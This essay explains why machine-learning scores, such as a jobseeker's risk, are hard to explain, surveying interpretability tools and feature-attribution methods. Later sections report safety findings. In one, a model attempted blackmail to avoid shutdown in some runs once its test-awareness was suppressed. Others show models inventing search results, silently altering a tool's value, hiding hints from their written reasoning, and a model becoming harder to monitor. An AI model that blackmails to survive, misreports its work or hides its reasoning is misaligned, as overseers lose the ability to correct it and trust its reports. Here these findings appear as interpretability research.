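Here $g_s$ is the nonlinear pattern in the old place and $g_t$ is the one in the new place. The term $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$ is the average square of the old pattern, and $\langle g_s,g_t\rangle$ is the average product of the two. For the shift of 3 points this gives $100-2\times 30=40$, which is the difference between $7^2$ and $3^2$.

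The formula assumes that both places have the same mix of clients and the same linear pattern, and that both models have learned the old patterns perfectly. Lin and colleagues stress that linear models have no general advantage. A flexible model does better if the nonlinear pattern is stable, and a linear model also fails if the linear pattern changes.

Lin and colleagues also describe why interactions can be hard to learn from incomplete records. Suppose a recorded property has a correlation of 0.5 with the condition that matters, and both follow a normal distribution. A linear effect of that condition keeps half its size in the recorded data, a quadratic effect keeps a quarter, and a cubic effect keeps an eighth. The effects are still there, but they are harder to tell from noise when data is limited. They mention a large scientific collaboration in which many teams tried to predict people's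 life outcomes and achieved only limited accuracy for several of those outcomes.

Before Karin's office accepts a network it can't explain, it should therefore compare the network with the best simple model it can find. It should test both on clients from another district or a later year, because a random sample of the old records contains the same local patterns as the training data. If the points table does as well as the network, the office doesn't need to summarise a large model.

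### Short and understandable are different things

Rao equates the complexity of a function with the minimum cognitive resources someone needs to understand its behaviour. The Collatz problem in number theory shows why this can't be right. The rule is to start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and repeat until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. A child can follow the rule, and the program fits on one line, but mathematicians have not proved that every starting number reaches 1.

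Suppose the office trains a network with a million weights on the records of 20,000 clients. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes up 16 million bits. The records contain 50 properties and one outcome per client, about a million bits in total. Anyone who has the records, the training program and its initial settings can in principle reproduce the network exactly. Together, these are therefore a completely faithful explanation of the network by Suzuki and Wang's definition, and probably a much shorter one than the weights. But Karin would learn nothing from them about why her risk is 62%. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a short explanation may not be interpretable, and that their theory ignores how long a program takes to run.

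They do hold that an interpretable explanation has to be short, but whether it does depends on what the person wants to do with it. The directory of 10,000 telephone numbers has exactly as many digits as the record for memorising pi, and hardly anyone could learn it by heart. But anyone can look up a name, find the number and ring it to see if it is right. People can therefore trace or contest a single output even though the directory is too long for them to predict its outputs from memory.

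People reading an explanation also have knowledge that a short program lacks. Most readers who see the words "most toxic first" know roughly how a feed will rank its posts, even though the ranking may come from an enormous network, as it did in Popowski and colleagues' experiment. A program that started from nothing would need a long definition of "toxic". In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the constant $c$ includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation, and a longer interpreter makes the bound weaker. If the interpreter had to contain everything an adult knows about language and other people, the bound would allow very short explanations even of complex answers. How short an explanation can be therefore depends partly on whether the features a model has learned match concepts the reader already has.

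## Can the properties a model has learned be named and followed?

If Karin's office scores clients with a neural network, an explanation of her 62% may have to mention learned features. Somebody has to find those features, name them and work out which ones produced her result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to do this, mostly with large language models. So far they are better at naming common features than at tracing how features produce a whole output.

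### More features than neurons

A single neuron often responds to several different things rather than standing for one. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, examined a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of values across many neurons, and can store more directions than it has neurons.

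Two neurons can represent three features, for example. The value of one neuron sets a point's horizontal position, and the value of the other sets its vertical position. Three arrows of length 1 start at the centre, 120 degrees apart, and stand for "French", "law" and "football". The reading for a feature is how far the point lies along its arrow, with negative distances counted as zero. For a French recipe, the point is at the tip of the "French" arrow, which gives 1 for French and 0 for the other two. When a text has several features, their arrows add together. For a French contract, French and law therefore both read ½ instead of 1. For a French contract with a football club, the three arrows cancel out and the point is back at the centre, as if the text had none of the features. The arrangement works as long as the features are rarely active together.

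A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first, meaning the values of the neurons in one of its layers. For activations $a$, it gives each entry $j$ in a dictionary a strength $f_j$ of zero or more, and rebuilds the activations as $\hat a=c+\sum_j f_j d_j$. Here $d_j$ is the entry's direction, with length 1, and $c$ is a constant. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises, on average over many texts,

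$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some later versions drop this penalty and allow only a fixed number of active entries. Neither version gives the meaning of an entry, so a person or another model still has to read the texts that activate it and choose a name.

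In 2024, Anthropic extracted dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI extracted one with 16 million from GPT-4. On average, fewer than 300 of Anthropic's entries were active on each token (a word or part of a word). Many entries had obvious names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. About two thirds of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

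The entries also changed with the size of the dictionary. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven finer ones. This is called feature splitting, and the penalty in the formula helps to explain it. Suppose "nurse" and "night work" are directions at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. The penalty for using both entries is $2\lambda$. A single entry that points halfway between them can give the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room and night nurses come up often enough, training will therefore favour a separate entry for them. The number of features is partly the researchers' choice, so no one dictionary should be treated as the list of concepts that a network uses.

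The dictionaries are also incomplete. Anthropic's reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activations, the model performed about as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

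Researchers later became somewhat less enthusiastic about the method. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes, which are small models trained to detect one chosen concept in the activations. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) still uses them, but as one tool among several. It points out that training a dictionary takes a lot of compute and that each feature must then be interpreted. A probe avoids that second step because the researcher chooses the concept in advance, but for the same reason it can't find a concept that nobody thought of.

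### Features without a name

Medical images provide clear evidence that networks use patterns no expert has described. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the retina from about 284,000 patients. The networks estimated new patients' ages with an average error of about three years. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, they could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph.

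Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could also identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. They tested possible explanations such as body mass index, breast density and the patients' diseases, but none accounted for much of the result. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

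These results show that the information is in the images, but not that it describes the body. William Lotter later found that the way staff took and processed chest X-rays influenced the networks' predictions of race. An unnamed feature may therefore reflect anatomy, a particular hospital's equipment, or both. Its source matters little when the network guesses a patient's sex, which the file already records, but a great deal when the feature contributes to a diagnosis, because the doctor can't look at the image and judge whether the feature should count. Karin's office has a similar problem if its network has learned a feature that tracks ethnicity from postcode, school and previous jobs, even if the office removed ethnicity from the input.

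Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a feature that has no name. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This doesn't show that the network uses those concepts to choose its moves, because a probe may detect information that a network contains but doesn't use.

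The match with human concepts may also be weakest in a network's deeper layers, where it does its most advanced processing. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers.

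In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network that was more strongly active at every step of the chosen line than in the rejected ones, and involved as few neurons as possible. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

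The researchers filtered the candidates in two ways. They tested whether a concept was teachable by showing example positions to another AI system that lacked it and checking whether that system improved faster on similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They tested whether a concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. In two late layers of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from the grandmasters' games. The researchers kept concepts that depended on the extra directions.

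*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the later version of the work, gives an example. White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes several moves and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but they say such labels oversimplify, so they taught the concepts through examples, without naming them.

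Four of the world's top grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before, respectively. All four improved, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. They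 also report a case where a player failed to learn.

The experiment is still good evidence that a person can sometimes learn a concept from a network before anyone has named it. It doesn't show how often this is possible, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates as unteachable. The students also knew a great deal about chess, and Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. To learn an unnamed feature of unemployed people in the same way, a caseworker would need many examples and a reliable answer for each. Chess players can check an unfamiliar plan by playing it out against a strong program, but a caseworker has to wait a year to see whether a client found work, and even then she learns only one outcome of an uncertain process.

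The grandmasters mainly learned to predict AlphaZero's moves, not to give reasons for them. Karin would not be satisfied if the caseworker told her, "After studying 500 files, I can feel that you are the sort of client the network rates as high risk."

### Following one output through the network

Even a complete dictionary of well-named features would not show which ones produced a particular output. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show this for language models. In these diagrams, the points are features and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next, from the words of the prompt to the word the model produces.

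To build one, researchers first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation in the model's layers and not just the activations. Then they run the model on one prompt and hold fixed the pattern of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. This makes the value of each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus an error term for whatever the dictionary missed. The researchers remove the weak contributions, group similar features by hand, and name the groups.

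For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin", and another path from "capital". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for answering "Austin" has a value of 5. "Texas" contributes 3, "capital" contributes 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 is error. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the value of "Texas", it indirectly contributes 2.4 of the 5. To check that the middle step is real, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

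This check makes a graph much better evidence than a plausible story. Someone who knows geography could give the same explanation without having seen the model, but only an experiment can show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) singled out a less obvious finding, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that some of the model's features don't belong to any one language.

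However, the researchers estimated that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were the successes. Even those graphs were not complete traces. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took them a few hours. If every attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, each useful graph takes an average of 12 hours of expert work. A jobseeker's file may be much longer than these prompts, at several thousand words.

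The graphs may leave out information a reviewer needs. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can't show why the model took information from one word and ignored another. Suppose the office has a language model read Karin's whole file, and the model relies on a note from 2019 although a later note corrects it. The graph might correctly trace the old note's effect on the output without showing why the correction had no effect. The error terms are another gap, since nobody has named what is in them.

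### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues propose a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a dictionary. It gives a list of words that the activations at one point in a language model tend to make it produce, either immediately or later. The lens depends on an average over many texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

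Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ shifts $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, because in a single text a pattern's general tendency to bring up a word is mixed up with its particular use there. To read a layer's activations at a token, they multiply the activations by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

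In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but as it copied the word "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

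The J-space is the set of states that a few of these word directions can describe. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. This small part has a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers split the pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder outside it. When they replaced the part inside with that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the part outside, adjusted to the same strength.

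That result is also a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. If 6% of the variance can determine what a model reports, the third that Anthropic's dictionaries left unexplained in 2024 could contain something decisive or nothing of interest, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

The lens is most useful where an output conceals something. In a safety test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its answer and reported other results it had invented. The readout at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had not simply missed the search results, as someone who saw only the answer might think.

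In a different test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the directions for such words. Because suppressing these directions changed the model's behaviour, the words were more than a plausible description of its state.

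A reviewer who relies on the readout may miss what produced the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked it to continue the passage, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared when they asked about the time of the events, though the model had used the same information in both cases. So if "ethnicity" is missing from the readout for Karin's file, that is weak evidence that ethnicity played no part.

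The gap may be especially large for simple labels. The researchers suppressed the strongest directions in the J-space and tested the model on 14 tasks. It could no longer solve most problems that required several silent steps, and it got much worse at translation and summaries. But its scores hardly changed when it classified the sentiment of a text, judged whether a sentence was grammatical, or answered multiple-choice questions. Although none of the tasks was a risk assessment, sorting clients into high and low risk seems closer to classifying sentiment than to solving a multi-step problem, so a model could perhaps do it with little trace in the J-space.

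The readout is an unordered list of single tokens, which causes further difficulties. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. If the readout for Karin's file contains "licence", "mother" and "village", the reader can't tell whether Karin or her mother lacks a licence. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. The researchers could not make sense of some later ones either, and don't know whether these are noise or concepts without a one-word name.

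Most of the experiments used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the main results were also checked on two others from the same company. The method also works only on models that produce words. A network that takes 50 properties of a jobseeker and returns a probability has no vocabulary to express its features in.

### Labels written by machines

Naming 34 million dictionary entries at one minute each would take a person more than 300 working years. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels. They give a model passages that strongly activate a feature, and it outputs a possible description of what the passages have in common. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

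OpenAI scored each label by having a model predict, from the label alone, how active the neuron would be on each word of new passages. The score was based on how well these predictions correlated with the neuron's real activity. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8. Single neurons are hard to label because of superposition, and labels for dictionary entries usually do better. Later researchers often use a simpler test, in which a model reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature.

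A label can score very well on this simpler test and still be far too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to nurses who work nights, who appear in 100 of a million passages, and its label is "health care", which fits 10,000 passages, including those 100. The test uses equal numbers of active passages and randomly chosen inactive ones. The label fits all the active passages and wrongly fits only about 1% of the inactive ones, so it scores 99.5%. Yet only 1% of the passages about health care activate the feature. If Karin's letter says that "health care" raised her score, the reason is true but too vague for her to contest. A better test would include near misses, such as passages about nurses who work days.

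Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons more strictly in 2023. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the researchers found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the labels implied. A label can correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about what the feature does.

Newer tools describe a set of activations in ordinary sentences, without using a dictionary. Some put the activations into a prompt and have the model itself explain them. Others train a model to answer questions about the activations, or to describe them so fully that another model can reconstruct them from the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that such descriptions can express relations between concepts, which a list of single words can't, but that they take more computation and may contain claims with no basis in the activations.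 These claims are hard for a reviewer to spot because they read as smoothly as correct ones.

People can check a machine-written account without reading every weight if they can test its predictions. Suppose that, according to the account, feature 318 responds to clients without a driving licence and raises the score in villages. The reviewer can add a licence to the profile and see whether the feature switches off. They can also suppress the feature and see whether the score falls, then repeat this for a client in town. The computer does the calculations, and the reviewer only has to understand what each test should show.

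Such tests also work for a long account. If a reviewer picks 60 claims at random and all pass, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of the claims are wrong, since a higher rate would produce 60 passes in a row less than one time in twenty. The few claims that bear on Karin's score could still be among the wrong ones, so the reviewer should test those separately. The reviewer should also check for omissions, which are harder to sample because there is no list of them.

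### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps look like a trace that anyone can read, and some of them contribute to the result. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. They conclude that the written steps carry results the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

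But a model's written explanation can also differ from its computation. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, where one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. That method gives the correct answer, 95, but the attribution graph showed that the model had used a different one. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two.

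Omissions are harder to notice. In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models changed their answers to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In a more recent example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong value from a software tool and replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The word "secret" appeared in the readout just after the wrong value arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra.

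Written reasoning can help Karin contest an output even if it is unfaithful. If it repeats the outdated entry about her driving licence or adds up her years of work incorrectly, she and a clerk can point out the mistake without knowing whether that step caused the result. But if every written step is correct, they can't conclude that the output is well founded unless they know that those steps produced it.

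## Is one output easier to explain than the whole model?

A reviewer who can't see inside a network can still change the input, run the model again and see how one output changes. An explanation built this way only has to hold for one person, or for people much like them, so it may be short even if the model is enormous. Rao shows that a local explanation never has to be more complex than a global one, because an explanation that is accurate for every input is also accurate near any single one. Rao also shows that the local explanation can be far simpler for smooth models.

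Suppose the office accepts an error of five percentage points, and one year of age never shifts the model's output by more than two points. If the model puts a 40-year-old client's risk at 55%, that figure is accurate enough for everyone within two and a half years of 40 whose profile is otherwise the same. Writing down that number takes a few bits, however many weights the model has.

This explanation contains no reasons, though, only the output and the statement that very similar people get a similar one. For larger regions, Rao claims that the length of the explanation grows only with the logarithm of the radius. The proof divides the region into small cells and uses a short program to return the right value for each cell, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. The claim can't hold in general, because an explanation for a region that contains every input is a global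 explanation, and some smooth models have no short global explanation.

A local explanation doesn't show what the model would return outside the explanation's region, such as for a client of 50, or for the 40-year-old if she moved to another town. Two correct explanations can also seem to contradict each other, for example because a driving licence matters in one client's village but not in another client's town.

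### Dividing up a score

Many local explanations divide an output among the properties that produced it. Suppose a neighbouring office has its own points table with 50 yes-or-no properties and a starting value of −3. It sends people on the course if their risk is at least 50%. One client, Jonas, has all 50 properties. Being over 50 adds 0.30 to his total, an earlier year without work adds 0.25, having no driving licence adds 0.20 and a last job in retail adds 0.15. The other 46 properties add 0.05 each.

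Statisticians call such a total the log-odds, because it is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The four largest properties add 0.9 and the other 46 add 2.3, so Jonas's total is 0.2 and his risk is 55%. The office's letter to him lists the four largest as the main reasons. If those four answers had been no, his risk would have been 33%. If instead the 46 answers the letter omits had been no, it would have been 11%. The letter is correct, but its four reasons account for only 28% of the rise from the starting value to his total. The rest comes from answers that each add too little to mention.

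With a points table, the weights show how much each property added. For models with interactions, the usual method is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory. It works as follows:

1. Start from the model's average output over a set of comparison cases.
2. Put the client's properties in some order and fix them at the client's values one at a time.
3. Note how much the average output changes when property $j$ gets its turn.
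4. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average change.

With $N$ for the set of all $n$ properties, the result is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when the properties in the group $S$ have the client's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With 50 properties, the sum has about 563 trillion terms for each property, so programs usually estimate it from a sample unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

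Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that SHAP, the best-known program for this, recovers the weights of a linear model. If it compared Jonas with someone who answers no to everything, it would return the numbers in the points table. This works because the log-odds are a plain sum, but the probability isn't, so how much each answer changes it depends on the order they are added in. The four main reasons raise the probability by 6 percentage points, from 5% to 11%, if they come first, and by 22, from 33% to 55%, if they come last.

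Interactions cause the same difficulty. In the earlier rule, having no licence adds 0.4, but only in villages. Suppose the comparison case is someone in town who drives. For a villager without a licence, whichever of the two properties is added second gets the whole 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. But passing a driving test would remove the full 0.4. Shapley values share out a joint effect fairly, but they are the wrong numbers for predicting what would happen if someone changed one property.

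*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can go badly wrong. Its theorem covers all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the client's output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects, each property's contribution depends only on that property's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a comparison input to the client.

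Suppose a model uses only age and returns a risk of 40% for a 40-year-old client and 50% on average. Completeness then requires age to contribute −10 points. The client might conclude that her risk falls as she gets older, but it may have been lowest at 38 and already be rising at 40. Changing the model's outputs for 60-year-olds would change the average, and therefore the contribution of her age, even if the outputs near 40 stayed the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any contribution is compatible with any behaviour near the client. Someone who sees only the contribution may therefore do no better than chance at telling whether a higher value of the feature would raise or lower the output.

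The theorem exempts linear models and requires properties that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no answers. It also concerns the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the sign of the contribution is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases, which is poor but usually better than chance.

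The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are more worrying. The researchers trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, changed one property at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the output changed as the contributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether raising a property would raise the output and on whether the property mattered locally at all. On simple tables, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the 40-year-old, this means entering ages of 39, 41 and 42 and comparing the outputs.

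Another possible remedy is to give a group of properties one joint contribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that contributions for single properties can fail even for extremely simple models if the properties are correlated, but it proves a positive result for groups. In the village example, a contribution of 0.4 for "lives in a village and can't drive" would be accurate and easy to understand, though a group of twelve properties with no common theme would be much harder to explain.

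### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the profile that would have led to a different output. To find one, a program needs a measure of the distance between profiles, such as the number of changed answers. It then tries profiles close to the client's, runs the model on each, and returns the nearest one with a different output.

Jonas avoids the course if his total falls below zero, so a change has to lower it by more than 0.2. Two changes would each be enough, but he can't make either of them. If he were not over 50, his risk would be 47.5%, and without the earlier year out of work it would be 48.8%. He could get a driving licence, but that would lower his risk to exactly 50%, and he would still have to attend.

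The search is more useful to Jonas if it includes only things he can change, but then it has many answers. A licence plus any one of the 46 small properties would be enough, which gives 46 pairs. Any five of the small properties would also be enough, and there are 1,370,754 such groups. Each of these changes is minimal, because no part of it would be enough alone. Günther and colleagues also note that counterfactuals are not always unique. The office therefore has a lot of freedom in what it tells Jonas. It could mention his age, which he can't change, or five small changes he could make by the summer.

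A single run of the model can confirm or refute a counterfactual, which is one clear advantage over Shapley values. But a counterfactual describes a change in the file with everything else held fixed. If Jonas gets a licence, he may also start applying for jobs further away, which could change other answers. The office may also have a new version of the model by the time he passes the test.

### Facts that settle the output

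A sufficient reason is a set of properties whose values fix the output, whatever the values of the others. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes how to find the smallest one for a points table. The method ranks the properties by how strongly they support the output, then adds them to the set in that order until even the least favourable values for the rest can't reverse the output.

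A clerk could check the model's sum by hand, but the shortest exact reason for its decision about Jonas includes 46 of the 50 properties. His total is 0.2 above the line, so the reason can leave out only four of the small properties.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers often criticise such strict definitions as too demanding. A common alternative requires only that the output stays the same with high probability, such as 95%, when the other inputs vary at random. Subercaseaux and colleagues give an extreme example. A linear model has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, the first with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1, and returns a positive result when the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to at least 1,250. If all the answers are yes, an exact reason needs 251 inputs, but the first input alone gives the same result with a probability of at least 99.9999%.

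Allowing probabilistic reasons hardly helps Jonas. If a coin toss decides each answer outside the reason, the reason must include 45 properties to give the same result 95% of the time, and 41 to give it 50% of the time. With only the four main reasons in his letter fixed, he would stay on the course about once in 390 million tries. Short probabilistic reasons exist when a few properties dominate, but not when the result depends on many small ones added together.

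The probability also depends on how the other properties vary. If nine clients in ten answer yes to each of the 46 small questions, and each answer is independent of the others, the four main reasons secure the decision with a probability of 51%. Real clients don't answer at random, so an office that quotes such a percentage should state which population it used.

In the reverse calculation, the 46 small answers stay as they are and coin tosses decide the four main ones. The output then changes 81% of the time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls a set like these four a probabilistic contrastive reason. The four answers are therefore usually enough to undo the decision but far from enough to secure it. If Jonas reads the phrase "main reasons", he can't tell whether the office means answers that could undo the decision or answers that secure it.

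Finding the smallest reason for a more complex model's output takes a great deal of computation. The problem is NP-hard for decision trees, meaning that every known method can take impractically long as the number of properties grows, and it is harder still for neural networks. Even if the smallest reason were known to have exactly ten of 50 properties, there would be about 10 billion groups to consider. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that the problem remains hard for trees and networks when the reason only has to hold with a probability below 100%, and that even approximating the smallest size is hard. They contribute an efficient method for linear models, which works if the user accepts a small tolerance in the probability. They argue that a bank customer won't care whether a reason holds for 95% of applicants or 94.9997%.

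Checking a proposed reason takes much less computation than finding the shortest one. A reviewer can fix the properties listed in the reason, draw the others at random, run the model and count how often the output stays the same. By a standard bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability that it stays the same to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of properties. An office can therefore give a reason that is short enough to read, even if it isn't the shortest possible, and publish its tested error rate.

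Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend this approach. In their invented loan example, an exact reason for an approval has six conditions, but using only two of them, on income and debt, leaves an error of 2%. They also add weights to show how much each property raises or lowers the output. If a bank offers an applicant an interest rate of 8%, the explanation might be that a low debt ratio takes off 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. The user sets the maximum number of properties, and the contributions must add up to the actual output.

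This is easy to read, but the few chosen weights also include effects of the properties left out. If Jonas's explanation used four properties, their weights would differ from those in the points table. Koriche and colleagues therefore also bound the explanation's error. The *fidelity error* is how far the short sum is from the model's output on random profiles. The *relevance error* is how much the model's output varies among profiles that the explanation treats as equivalent to the client's. The relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error, where $k$ is the number of properties and $\sigma$ controls how closely the random profiles resemble the client's.

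With seven properties and $\sigma=0$, where all profiles are equally likely, the factor is 128, so the guarantee is nearly useless. With $\sigma=3$, random profiles differ from the client's in about 2.4 of 50 answers on average. The factor is then 1.4, so a fidelity error of 5% guarantees a relevance error of at most 7%. The guarantee is therefore useful only for profiles close to the client's. In tests, the new methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, an established program that fits a simple weighted sum near one input. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, but its sum didn't reproduce the output it was supposed to explain.

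### When explanations disagree

Shapley values, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons differ for Jonas because they answer different questions. Methods meant to answer the same question can also disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. If one method ranks age first and another ranks it tenth, a practitioner usually has little evidence for choosing between them.

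*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. But agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate. In the example with age, every complete method gives a contribution of −10 points, which is misleading about what happens at 41. The paper takes no position on how much explanations are worth in general and treats them as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification. This more limited use seems defensible, because if a watermark contributes heavily to the diagnosis from an X-ray, an engineer knows what to test next, even if the number itself is unreliable.

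Günther and colleagues are more sceptical. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. Suppose Jonas knows only that an office uses some decision tree, with no limit on its size. His output rules out some trees, and his Shapley values rule out more. But the remaining trees could still give other clients any output, so as a set they are as flexible as before. Günther and colleagues prove this for SHAP on decision trees, and a similar result for counterfactuals on models whose outputs change smoothly.

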